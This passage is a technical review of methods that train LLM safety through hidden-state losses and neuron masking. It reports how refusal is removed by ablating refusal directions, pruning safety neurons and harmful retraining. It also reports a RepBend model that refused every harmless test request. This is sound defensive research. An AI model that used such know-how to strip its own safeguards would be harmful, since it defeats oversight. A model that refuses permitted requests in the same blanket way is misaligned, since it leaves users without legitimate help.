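total = ½‖h′(z) − h(z)‖ − α‖h′(x) − h(x)‖ − β × similarity + γ × KL

The first term in RepBend's loss keeps activations on safe text close to the original model's, and the second pushes activations on harmful answers away from the original model's. Similarity is the average cosine between the new model's activations on different harmful requests. Raising it makes the model respond to them all similarly, ideally with a refusal. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities on safe text have drifted. Rerouting stops once the new activations are perpendicular to the original ones, but RepBend's second term can keep falling as they move further apart. Yousefpour and colleagues stop training after a fixed number of steps and report that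 the results can be sensitive to the coefficients.

### Which weights each method trains

Several of these methods use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The change to W has a rank of at most 16.

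| Method | Where the loss applies | Weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting, text models | Layers 10 and 20 for the rerouting term | All linear layers in layers 0 to 20 | Yes |
| Representation rerouting, image-and-text model | Layer 16 for the rerouting term | Adapters in layers 14 to 16 | Yes |
| RMU (as CUT) | One chosen layer, ℓ | MLP weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ | No |
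| RepNoise | Every layer for noise and ascent; output tokens for stability | All layers | No |
| RepBend | Every layer for safe text; layer 20 to the last for harmful answers; output probabilities for KL | All linear layers in the model | Yes, rank 16 |

Representation rerouting left the last 11 of 32 layers unchanged in both text models that Zou and colleagues trained. In Llama 3 8B, it still lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) over ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8%. In the image-and-text model, with adapters in only three layers, ASR under optimised images fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. Hidden-state training can therefore work while changing less than a tenth of a model's layers.

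Activations can change in many more layers than weights do. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations at every layer of their unlearned models to test whether the hazardous knowledge was still recoverable. Accuracy was only slightly above chance. But unlearning had changed the MLP weights in just three layers, and any differences in later layers came only from altered input. In earlier layers, the activations were identical to the original model's, so unlearning can't explain the classifiers' poor results there.

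The choice of which modules to train can also determine where a comparison of weights will find changes. Li and colleagues trained only MLPs because they believe MLPs encode knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) likewise describes RMU as acting within a small window of MLP layers. Every difference between such a model and the original would be in the MLPs, but this would not be evidence that hazardous knowledge is stored there.

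Papers that use the same method can train different weights. When Yousefpour and colleagues ran RMU as a baseline, they used LoRA and trained the MLPs in every layer instead of in three. For representation rerouting, they put adapters throughout the model, whereas Zou and colleagues had stopped at layer 20. If no part of the loss applied above layer 20, the adapters above it did nothing, because a LoRA adapter starts with no effect on the model and can't change without a gradient. A list of trainable weights can therefore include some that the loss can't change.

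Yousefpour and colleagues apply RepBend's loss on harmful answers from layer 20 upwards because they consider the later layers responsible for generating harmful content, and these layers worked best in their search. This choice determines where the activations have to differ, but the weights that make them differ can be in any layer, including those before layer 20.

### What retain terms and extra target layers change

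Retain terms can extend the reach of training. In the three-layer network, suppose the hidden-state loss has lowered w₂ from 3 to 2, and that harmless inputs pass through the same weights. A harmless input of 1 now gives an output of 4 instead of 6. A retain loss on h₂ has no gradient for w₃, but a retain loss on the output, ½(y − 6)², gives

∂L/∂w₃ = (y − 6) × h₂ = −2 × 4 = −8

Training therefore raises w₃ to repair the damage. Comparing the weights before and after would show a change in the last layer, although it was made only to preserve ordinary behaviour. In this simple network, the change would even undo part of the safety training, because harmful inputs also pass through w₃.

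RepBend's KL term and RepNoise's stability term both depend on the model's output, so they can change late layers. In both methods, the terms for harmful text also extend to the last layer, which makes it hard to tell which part of the loss caused a change in those layers.

A loss measured at several layers still can't change the weights after the last of them. The gradients of ½h₁² + ½h₂² are 20 for w₁, 12 for w₂ and 0 for w₃. The loss also doesn't force every earlier layer to change, since setting w₁ to zero makes both h₁ and h₂ zero, whatever w₂ is. Adding the target on h₁ makes the solution more concentrated, because setting either w₁ or w₂ to zero is enough for a loss on h₂ alone, but only w₁ can bring h₁ to zero.

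The imbalance between early and late layers remains in real transformers, even though their layers are non-linear and the retain terms rule out crude solutions. RepNoise has a noise term for each of Llama 2's 32 layers. Weights in the first layer can affect all 32 terms, while weights in the last layer can affect only one.

This imbalance may explain why Rosati and colleagues' defence failed when they froze the earliest layers but worked almost as well when they froze the last twelve. When the earliest layers are frozen, their activations can't change (unless the token embeddings do), so training can't improve the 11 noise terms measured there. When the last layers are frozen, every noise term can still improve, because changes to earlier layers alter the last layers' inputs. Freezing the output matrix also made no real difference, with harmfulness scores of 0.08 to 0.11.

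Freezing the middle layers made protection against the stronger attacks much weaker, even though changes in the earliest layers could still affect every noise term. A layer's ability to affect these terms therefore does not fully explain its role in protection. The middle layers may be better placed to turn harmful activations into noise without damaging harmless ones.

### Perturbing activations while keeping an output loss

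Some methods alter a model's activations during training but compute the loss on its output. In latent adversarial training, researchers add a small disturbance to the residual stream and train the model to behave well in spite of it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two functions in sequence. The first, f, turns a text x into activations, and the second, g, turns those into output probabilities. The training loss is

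L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where δ is the disturbance and y is now the desired answer. An optimiser searches for the δ that does the most damage without exceeding a set length, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

Suppose a disturbance of 1 raises h₁ from 2 to 3 in the three-layer network, so that h₂ and the output both become 9. The gradients of the output loss, ½y², are then 27 for w₁, 27 for w₂ and 81 for w₃. All three are nonzero, so the loss can change every weight, including w₁, which comes before the disturbance.

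Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden states but computes its loss on the model's output, so it belongs with output supervision when methods are classified by loss. Researchers sometimes group it with circuit breakers as a "latent" or "representation" method. Methods can vary independently in where the loss applies, where the perturbation is added and which weights are trainable, none of which can be inferred from that label. For example, someone could perturb layer 8, compute the loss on the output and train only layers 20 to 31.

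Where the disturbance is added may still affect where safety ends up. Later layers can learn to correct for it. Earlier layers can't respond to it, but they can strengthen the signal about harm so that a disturbance of limited size has less effect. The formula allows both, and only an experiment can show which one a trained model relies on.

### Which layer to choose

A loss at a later layer can change more weights but doesn't necessarily work better. Wang and colleagues tested RMU on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 trained on facts about invented authors from the TOFU data set. They tried to remove the facts about 5% of the authors and keep the rest. They compared targets at layers 11, 22 and 33, where 33 is the last set of activations before the output matrix.

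Their measure, the G-effect, is the product of two gradients:

G-effect = ∇R · ∇L

L is the unlearning loss, and R is the model's ordinary token loss on some text. If the product is negative, a small step that lowers L raises R, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. A good method should make the product clearly negative for the facts to be forgotten and zero or above for everything else.

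RMU's results varied greatly with the target layer. Layer 22 looked better than the other two layers tested, even though a loss at layer 33 can in principle change weights in every layer below it. The results were also sensitive to c, the length of the target activation, and a bad choice could work against unlearning. Wherever RMU did remove the targeted facts, it damaged other knowledge about as much.

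In a later benchmark, Wang and colleagues tuned the settings and used layer 21. On a scale where 0 means that none of the facts are recoverable, RMU lowered the score for the targeted authors from 0.77 to 0, but it also lowered the score for the other authors from 0.83 to 0.13. A weighted form of gradient ascent, which works only on output tokens, reached 0.01 for the targeted authors and 0.47 for the others. All the methods had an added KL penalty on the model's outputs, so RMU was not a pure hidden-state loss there.

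Li and colleagues had much better results with CUT. In Zephyr 7B, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The difference may come from how similar the text to forget was to the text to retain. In TOFU, a model has to forget some authors and remember others described in the same way. Li and colleagues used biology papers and code as the text to forget and Wikipedia as the text to retain, after finding that the method worked better when the two were clearly distinct. Even so, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 22.9% in virology, a subject close to the hazardous material.

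Zou and colleagues also had trouble with random targets. When they replaced the cosine term in representation rerouting with RMU's loss, training failed to converge. Training towards a new random vector at each step worked if all the vector's entries were positive, though it gave less protection than the cosine term. It failed if the entries were centred on zero. Hidden-state losses with similar descriptions can therefore behave very differently at the same layers.

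The choice of retain term also affects stability. Wang and colleagues combined an output-based unlearning loss with several retain terms and found that a penalty on activations gave erratic results, while a KL penalty on outputs worked best. Using the KL penalty improves stability, but it also lets training change layers that the hidden-state loss can't reach.

### What the design leaves open

Output losses can reach every layer, but they don't affect all layers equally, so a researcher can't tell how much training will change a weight just from knowing that a gradient reaches it. Wang and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent had a much larger G-effect in layers 1 to 11 than in the middle or late layers.

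Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 the beginning of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without their circuit breakers. The activations diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards but hardly differed at layer 5. Zou and colleagues had expected this because they applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. But the adapters started at layer 0 and the gradient could reach all of them, so the activations at layer 5 could also have changed.

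A rank-16 LoRA adapter limits the stable rank of the change to each matrix to 16, so a low stable rank is not in itself a finding. Researchers still have to measure whether training uses all 16 directions or relies mainly on one or two.

Researchers have to find out which weights the finished model's safety depends on. Developers usually add circuit breakers to models that already refuse harmful requests, and the original refusal mechanism may still depend on the same small set of weights as before. If researchers prune such a model and count only refusals, they may find that mechanism and miss the one the circuit breakers added. They also need to check whether the model can still write a coherent harmful answer after it stops refusing.

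## Where did safety end up in models trained on their hidden states?

No published study appears to have trained one copy of a model to refuse and another on its hidden states, then run the same pruning or transplant test on both. Researchers have gathered less direct evidence by measuring how far hidden-state training moved each layer, freezing parts of a model during training, and examining how harm and refusal appear in the activations afterwards. Their results suggest that this training can change a model at many depths, but give little reason to think that the resulting safety depends equally on all of them.

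### Weight distances in RepNoise

The first direct evidence came in 2024 from Rosati and colleagues, who compared two defended versions of Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model layer by layer. One was trained with RepNoise and the other with what they call adversarial loss, which raises the token loss on harmful answers and keeps it low on harmless ones, without a noise term. The largest weight differences with adversarial loss were in the last layers, and they call that defence superficial. The differences were spread more evenly across the layers with RepNoise.

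However, Rosati and colleagues measured these distances from a harmfully retrained copy of Llama 2, so each one includes the effect of that retraining. If D is the change a defence made to a layer, and H is the change that harmful retraining made to the same layer, then

‖D − H‖² = ‖D‖² + ‖H‖² − 2 D·H

Suppose retraining moved two layers by 3 each, and a defence moved the first by 4, at right angles to H, and did not move the second. The distances are then 5 and 3, so the defence looks fairly evenly spread even though all of it is in one layer.

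Both defences have the same reference model, so H alone can't explain the contrast between them. RepNoise probably changed the early and middle layers more than adversarial loss. But this doesn't show how RepNoise compares with refusal training, because adversarial loss makes harmful answers less likely without teaching the model to refuse. Rosati and colleagues trained a version on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions, but they used it only to test resistance to harmful retraining and left it out of the weight comparison.

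Besides adding the noise term, RepNoise raises the loss on harmful answers at every layer, while the formula for adversarial loss raises it only at the output. This difference could explain RepNoise's more even profile, and the noise term may have contributed little to it.

### The layers that RepNoise needs

The freezing experiment is better evidence because it is a causal test. The table shows its full results as harmfulness scores, which an automatic classifier assigned after three kinds of harmful retraining.

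| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, larger training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output matrix only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

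The defence depends on which layers can change, so if it needs depth, as Rosati and colleagues conclude, depth must mean more than a large number of trainable layers. Freezing layers 0 to 10 leaves 21 layers trainable, and the defence fails completely. Freezing layers 20 to 31 leaves only 20 trainable, but the defence works almost as well as with no layers frozen.

The table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs, so the odd 0.67 with only the last layer frozen could be partly chance, and so could some of the other figures.

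The weight distances and the freezing results together show that a layer can change without that change being necessary for the defence. RepNoise changed the last twelve layers when they weren't frozen, but the defence also worked when they were. The changes could still contribute to protection in the fully trained version, because training with frozen layers may find another solution that makes up for their absence. Researchers could test this by restoring layers 20 to 31 of the finished RepNoise model to their original values and repeating the harmful retraining. Rosati and colleagues don't report such a test.

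### Harm in the activations of the RepNoise model

Rosati and colleagues also looked for traces of harm in the model's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. They applied the model's output matrix at each layer, which shows how likely the model would be to produce each text if it stopped there. Adversarial loss lowered the probability of harmful text mainly towards the last layer, while RepNoise lowered it more evenly. But RepNoise trains on almost exactly this quantity, since its loss on harmful answers uses the same output matrix at every layer. The even drop therefore shows that training achieved its target, but it is weak evidence that information about harm disappeared from every layer.

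Rosati and colleagues ran a more independent test with linear classifiers. For each model, they collected average activations at every layer on 15,000 examples, half of them unsafe. They trained a classifier on 80% of the examples and tested how well it recognised harm in the rest, repeating this ten times. The classifiers were less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original or the model trained with adversarial loss, and retraining the RepNoise model on harmful answers did not restore their accuracy.

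The RepNoise model evidently retained some information about harm. In its last layer, activations on harmful texts were much more alike than in the other models, but one of the two main directions of variation still separated them from activations on harmless texts. So a model may still be able to recognise harmful answers even if it writes them badly.

The classifier results come from an earlier version of RepNoise with the coefficient β set to 4 instead of 0.001, so the balance between the noise term and the loss on harmful answers may have been very different. The ten repetitions show how much the classifiers vary, but not how much the results would vary if the defence were trained again.

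In every model, including the undefended one, linear classifiers detected harm very poorly from the early layers and best from the middle ones. The early layers therefore seem to have held little information about harm for RepNoise to remove, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use. Yet freezing them ruined the defence, perhaps because their weights alter what the middle layers receive. That possibility fits the rival explanation that hidden-state training only moves where safety is concentrated.

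### What RepNoise protects

Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise neither improved nor weakened a model's safety in normal use. Before any retraining, the original model and the RepNoise version both had a harmfulness score of 0.05. Llama 2's refusals may still depend on the same weights as before RepNoise. The freezing table shows which parts of the model had to be trained for it to resist harmful retraining, a different property from refusal.

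The RepNoise model strongly resisted retraining in the main tests. Across six combinations of data and training strength, it scored 0.08 to 0.13, where lower is safer. The model with extra refusal training scored 0.74 to 0.76. Under the weakest retraining it scored 0.75, worse than the original model's 0.47, so the extra refusal examples gave no protection. The model with adversarial loss scored 0.26 under the weakest retraining and 0.64 to 0.77 under the rest. RepNoise reduced general ability only slightly, with the MMLU score falling from 0.46 to 0.45.

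Rosati and colleagues also left five kinds of harm, such as crime and violence, out of the defence and then retrained the model on each. Scores stayed between 0.00 and 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 without the defence. But these examples came from the same collection as the rest, and the defence could fail on harmful questions from a different collection. A defence trained on questions and answers didn't work on toxic text either. RepNoise may therefore have removed something more specific to its training data than information about harm in general.

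Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that stronger retraining can still defeat RepNoise and that its results are sensitive to the coefficients in the loss. RepNoise also requires pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which are expensive to collect.

### The optimiser also affects where changes go

RMU, a method that pushes activations on unwanted text towards a random vector, provides a second layer-by-layer profile. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. The paper mainly studies knowledge removal, so its results don't concern refusal. Li and colleagues originally trained the MLPs in just three layers, but Choi and colleagues update both attention and MLP matrices.

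They measured the average size of the weight change at each training step in every block (one attention part and the MLP that follows it). They compared this with how strongly the gradients for forgetting and retaining disagreed there at the start of training. With AdamW, the standard optimiser, the early and middle blocks changed relatively little, although the gradients disagreed most there. SOAP, an alternative optimiser, changed those blocks more, especially block 1.

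At the start of training, this "disagreement" depends only on the forget term. RMU's retain term is the squared distance between the new and original activations on harmless text, so both it and its gradient start at zero. The forget gradient is largest in the early and middle blocks, so a small weight change there would affect the forget loss most. The gradient doesn't identify which weights could remove the unwanted knowledge without harming anything else.

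AdamW's update sizes are also a poor guide to where a loss acts most strongly. In the simplified form that Choi and colleagues analyse, the optimiser ignores the size of each weight entry's gradient and uses only its sign:

new weight = old weight − η × sign(gradient)

where η is the step size. An entry with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 1. The full version averages over recent steps, so an entry moves less if its gradient keeps changing sign. Small updates in early blocks may therefore mean that different training examples pull those weights in opposite directions, and not that the blocks matter little to the loss.

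The alternative family of optimisers treats each matrix as a whole. If the gradient's singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, the ideal update is proportional to UVᵀ, which keeps the gradient's directions but gives them equal strength. For a gradient with singular values of 3, 1 and 1, this raises the stable rank from about 1.2 to 3. SOAP only approximates the ideal update, and the sum of many steps can have a different stable rank from a single step. Even so, the choice of optimiser alone can affect how many directions a change uses. Someone comparing a refusal-trained model with a hidden-state-trained model could mistake this for an effect of the loss.

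The two RMU versions performed fairly similarly despite their different profiles. On tests of forgetting facts about invented authors, the SOAP version scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the AdamW version on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and general usefulness that runs from 0 to 1. The difference was larger on a test about real people, where accuracy on closely related facts was 59% with SOAP and 46% with AdamW. The same hidden-state loss can therefore give similar results with its changes in different places, though some distributions of those changes seem to damage related knowledge less.

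### Latent adversarial training and the refusal direction

Latent adversarial training uses an output loss, but it disturbs a model's activations during training, so it is a useful test of whether intervening on the hidden states spreads refusal out. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected it to do so. They compared three versions of Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model: the original, one trained with disturbances to the residual stream at layer 4, and one trained with disturbances to the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

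The researchers computed the differences in activations between 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and split those differences into components. The stable ranks in the table follow from the first component's share. They also removed each model version's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests that version still refused.

| Version | First component | Second component | Stable rank | Refusals after removing its own direction (95% interval) |
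|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 2.0 | 20.4% (16.9% to 23.9%) |
| Disturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 2.3 | 38.1% (33.9% to 42.3%) |
| Disturbed layer 4 | 54% | 20% | Under 1.9 | 16.9% (13.7% to 20.1%) |

After latent adversarial training, two components accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with about 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the training concentrates refusal. This is a fair description of the top two components together, but most of the increase is in the second. The first component was about ten times as large as the second in the original model and less than three times as large after the training. Stable rank hardly changed. Refusal could also be described as going from one main direction to two.

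Abbas and colleagues also say that the latent version is more vulnerable than the original to losing its own refusal direction. The difference is only 3.5 percentage points, and the two intervals overlap. Its standard error would be about 2.4 points if the samples were independent, so the difference could easily be chance. All versions received the same requests, so comparing their answers request by request would be a more sensitive test. The advantage of the version with disturbed embeddings is much clearer. Its first component was also the smallest of any version, which fits Labunets's finding that removing one direction has less effect when the refusal signal has a higher stable rank.

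There is no sign that latent training moved refusal to other layers. Removing the refusal direction at layer 14 had the greatest effect in all three versions of the model. In the latent version, intervening at layers 2 to 4 produced unusually many invalid responses. Latent training had disturbed layer 4, which may explain the invalid responses there, but Abbas and colleagues have no explanation for layers 2 and 3.

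The study covers only activations in one model, and the weights that produce a concentrated signal could still be widely spread. But the result is evidence against the simpler expectation that disturbing hidden states will scatter the refusal signal itself.

### Retrained circuit breakers and RepBend

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare behaviour more broadly in *HARC*. They trained the same chat models with representation rerouting, RepBend and two output-supervised methods, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They also introduced their own hidden-state method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). It finds one activation direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, then trains the model so that harmful text activates both. Its loss also includes a token loss on refusals and a penalty for changing the output on harmless text.

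The harm scores below are averages over four sets of disguised harmful requests, where 0 means a firm refusal and 1 means full compliance. The other columns give the share of harmless requests in the XSTest collection that each model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, harm | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless refused | Qwen2.5 7B, harm | Qwen2.5 7B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
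| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

The hidden-state methods produced very different results. Rerouting worked well on Llama, with few unnecessary refusals, but protected Qwen only modestly, even after Chua and colleagues trained for longer and tried other target layers. RepBend made Qwen refuse every harmless request in the set. Chua and colleagues' version of the RepBend loss squares the distances between activations, while Yousefpour and colleagues' formula does not. Squaring makes the push away from the original activations grow as training proceeds, which may have contributed to these refusals.

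RepBend's results also show why tests of general ability need to include writing. The Qwen version scored 0.763 on MMLU, compared with 0.764 for the original model, but its score on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended answers, fell from 0.824 to 0.100. Most pruning studies of refusal have measured general ability with multiple-choice questions, on which this model would have looked almost undamaged.

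The comparison is also unmatched because supervised fine-tuning and HARC used the same training data while DPO and rerouting used different data, and each baseline has only one training run. A smaller experiment in the paper isolates the hidden-state losses much better. Chua and colleagues trained a version of HARC with the refusal loss and the penalty on harmless outputs but without the hidden-state losses. Adding those losses lowered the average harm score on three sets of requests from 0.233 to 0.120 in Llama and from 0.400 to 0.173 in Qwen. Chua and colleagues did not run a pruning test on these two versions, which would suit one well because they differ only in the hidden-state losses.

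They did examine where the activations changed. In Llama, they trained on layers 25 to 28, where the original model's harmfulness and refusal directions were most distinct. After training, the two directions were much better aligned in those layers, most of all at layer 27, and the alignment continued through layers 29 to 31. Earlier layers hardly changed by this measure. Qwen showed the same pattern around its trained layers, 21 to 24.

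HARC's training could have changed the weights in the early layers. A loss at layer 25 has a gradient for the weights in all the layers below it, and HARC's adapters contain about 84 million trainable parameters, which is the total for rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of all 32 layers. Chua and colleagues, however, attribute the lack of change in earlier layers to gradients not flowing back through positions that the loss doesn't penalise. The early weights may have changed little, or they may have changed in ways that don't align the two directions until later layers. Zou and colleagues' activation measurements leave the same uncertainty about representation rerouting.

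Chua and colleagues retrained the Llama versions on harmful examples. The HARC model lost its protection after about 160 examples, roughly as many as the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The rerouted model partly resisted up to about 400 examples. RepBend's score stayed at zero, but Chua and colleagues discount this because the model was already refusing nearly everything.

HARC's result shows that a loss on hidden states does not by itself make safety harder to remove. Chua and colleagues suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it acts on only two directions, while rerouting changes the whole activation at its target layers. On this view, the number of directions matters more than the number of layers, since HARC's loss covers four layers and rerouting's covers two. The models also differ in their data, losses and length of training, so this is only one possible explanation.

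### The closest matches to a direct test

Two studies that mainly test how well safeguards hold up have pruned models trained in different ways. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, pruned versions of one Llama 3 model trained with RMU, RepNoise or representation rerouting. They used the same general-purpose pruning method on each and did not target safety-critical weights. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that the suppression of hazardous knowledge in versions of one 7-billion-weight model depended on 0.9% of the weights after RMU, 2.0% after an output-based unlearning method and 2.4% after DPO training to refuse.

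The hidden-state method has the smallest share, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. This is weak evidence about hidden-state losses in general, because the training data differed between methods and the percentages concern accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge. A model can lose that accuracy without learning to refuse. RMU as Li and colleagues designed it also trains only a small part of the model, so its effects may depend on fewer weights than those of a method that trains most of it. Still, the result shows that training on hidden states doesn't guarantee a wider spread.

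Transplants have not answered this question either, because Zong and colleagues copied weights only from models with output-supervised safety training. Repeating their experiment with a donor trained on its hidden states would require care, because the choice of trainable weights can determine the result in advance. If training changed only three MLPs, for example, copying those three would transfer the whole effect. In a transplant experiment with circuit breakers, the recipient would usually refuse most harmful requests already, so counting refusals would be a poor test of whether the new safeguard had transferred.

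## Can training spread safety over more neurons on purpose?

Five methods from 2026 are designed to make refusal depend on more of a model. Four of them switch off the parts that refusal currently depends on, train the rest to refuse, and switch those parts back on at the end. The fifth, SafeNeuron, only freezes the neurons it identifies. All five compute their loss on the output, so if any of them works, spreading safety does not require a hidden-state loss.

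### Why switching neurons off makes others learn

Suppose a model's refusal score is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and the training loss is half the squared distance between that score and 1. If neuron A contributes 1 and neuron B contributes 0, the loss and B's gradient are both zero, so further refusal training changes nothing. Switching A off lowers the score to 0 and makes the gradient for B's contribution −1, so training raises B's contribution to 1. When A is switched back on, either neuron is enough by itself, which gives the model the spare capacity that a useful spread needs.

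Freezing A doesn't have this effect. SafeNeuron, as described in *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), finds neurons that react differently to safe and unsafe inputs, then holds them fixed during DPO. A frozen neuron still contributes to the score, so in the example B would learn nothing. DPO does give other weights something to learn, because it rewards a wider gap between the refusal and the harmful answer than the starting model has. But those weights could widen the gap by amplifying A's signal, which would leave refusal as dependent on A as before.

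Switching A off once also has a weakness, because B may become a new bottleneck, and removing both A and B would then end refusal. If training next switches off B but turns A back on, the score is 1 again without training having to build refusal into a third neuron. A method that repeats the procedure therefore has to keep the earlier neurons switched off, or otherwise stop refusal from returning to them.

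### Three methods that switch off neurons

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, introduce Distributed Safety Alignment. It begins by scoring every MLP neuron on refusals to harmful requests:

score = average of max(0, −a × ∂L/∂a)

Here a is the neuron's activation and L is the loss on the refusal. The product estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation dropped to zero, much as SNIP does for a weight. Unlike a SNIP score, this score is zero for a neuron whose activation makes refusal less likely. For example, if the activation is 2, a gradient of −0.5 gives a score of 1 and a gradient of 0.5 gives a score of 0.

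The 8,000 top-scoring neurons, about 1.5% of all MLP neurons in Qwen2.5 7B, stay off throughout training. The method also switches off each remaining neuron at random 15% of the time, a technique called dropout, to keep refusal from concentrating in another small group. Training changes only the MLP weights. The training data combines refusals to 2,000 harmful requests with ordinary answers, and the method switches off neurons in the same way for both.

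Xie and colleagues explain the effect of dropout with a simplified model in which each neuron j adds cⱼ to the margin by which the model prefers refusal. If dropout switches neurons off with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, the margin keeps its average but varies:

variance = p/(1 − p) × Σ cⱼ²

With p = 0.15, one neuron that contributes 1 gives a variance of about 0.18, while ten neurons that contribute 0.1 each give a total of about 0.018. Xie and colleagues' loss penalises variation, so training should favour many small contributions. They present this as a local explanation, not a guarantee that the model will have independent routes to refusal.

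*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also chooses its neurons once. It trains linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests by their MLP activations, and selects the neurons with unusually large positive coefficients. It turns these neurons off while the model learns the first 50 tokens of a refusal to harmful requests. It leaves them on for harmless requests, where the model learns to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model. Training uses only 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and can change every weight.

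Every 200 training steps, Gao and colleagues' NeuronGuard fits new classifiers and reselects the 5% of units in each layer that most strongly indicate a harmful request. Its safety loss has three parts: the token loss on a refusal with all units on, the same loss with the selected units off, and a penalty for any difference between the two sets of output probabilities. At the same time, the model learns an ordinary task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. When the safety and task gradients conflict, the method removes the conflicting part from one of them, chosen at random.

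Selecting neurons more often during training seems to make safety more robust to pruning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) after pruning was 4% when neurons were reselected every 200 steps, 10% at every 400 steps and 26% at every 800. It was 29% when Gao and colleagues used SafeNeuron's one-time selection instead. SafeNeuron also finds neurons in a different way, so the comparison between intervals is better evidence for the effect of repeated selection.

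Gao and colleagues also prove that their method lowers an upper limit on ASR. The proof assumes that an attacker can't exploit the neurons switched off during training, but these are switched back on in the finished model, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The proof also counts an attack as successful if it exploits any one safety neuron. If an attacker has a 0.1 probability of exploiting each neuron, the chance of success is 65% with ten safety neurons (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 88% with twenty. On that assumption, spreading safety over more neurons would make the model easier to attack.

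### Removing refusal directions one after another

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) works with directions in the activations instead of neurons. Coalson and Hong borrow the term "fail-closed" from systems that deny access when one of their parts breaks. They argue that current models fail open, because suppressing a single refusal direction is often enough to make the models comply.

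Their method runs for ten rounds. In each round it finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, adds it to those already found, and trains the model to refuse with all of them removed at every layer and token. On harmless requests nothing is removed, and a penalty keeps the output close to the original model's. The directions may overlap, so the method first converts them into perpendicular ones, the columns of a matrix Q, and then changes each activation h to

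h′ = h − QQᵀh

Suppose the directions found so far are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Together they span the first two coordinates, so removing both turns an activation of (2, 1, 3) into (0, 0, 3). Calculating the part along each direction separately and subtracting both would give (−1.2, −0.6, 3), because the directions overlap and the overlap would be subtracted twice.

In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the trained model raised ASR only from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a version with only the newest direction removed in each round, and removing directions from that model raised ASR steadily to 97%. It had learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but they didn't work independently. As with neurons A and B, the model can keep relying on earlier directions unless they stay off during training.

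The ten rounds produced directions that differed in how strongly they affected refusal. When Coalson and Hong added each direction to the activations on harmless requests, five of them lowered the share of requests the model answered to below 80%, and three of those lowered it to below 10%. The last five directions were hardly active on any prompt. Refusal also depends on more than these ten directions. Removing one direction newly computed from the finished model raised ASR to 17%, far more than removing all ten did.

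### Pruning the trained models

Xie and colleagues tested Distributed Safety Alignment by selecting about 3,700 safety-related MLP neurons separately in each trained model, removing them, and counting harmful answers to 313 requests. The "Further RLHF" rows show additional output-supervised safety training, which Xie and colleagues call RLHF-Safety and which, according to Ying and colleagues, uses DPO. SN-Tune, from Zhao and colleagues, strengthens neurons already identified as safety-related.

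| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 279 | 270 | 176 | 221 |
| SN-Tune | 273 | 258 | 166 | 214 |
| Further RLHF | 245 | 255 | 22 | 142 |
| SafeNeuron | 183 | 56 | 20 | 54 |
| Distributed Safety Alignment | 9 | 18 | 7 | 7 |

Distributed Safety Alignment had the fewest harmful answers in every model. The pruned Qwen 7B model still answered all the harmless requests in a separate check, and its accuracy on science questions fell only from 62.6% to 61.3%, so it was neither refusing everything nor badly damaged. The check on harmless requests is necessary because, with 1,000 neurons switched off in training instead of 8,000, the pruned model gave no harmful answers but answered only 32.5% of harmless requests.

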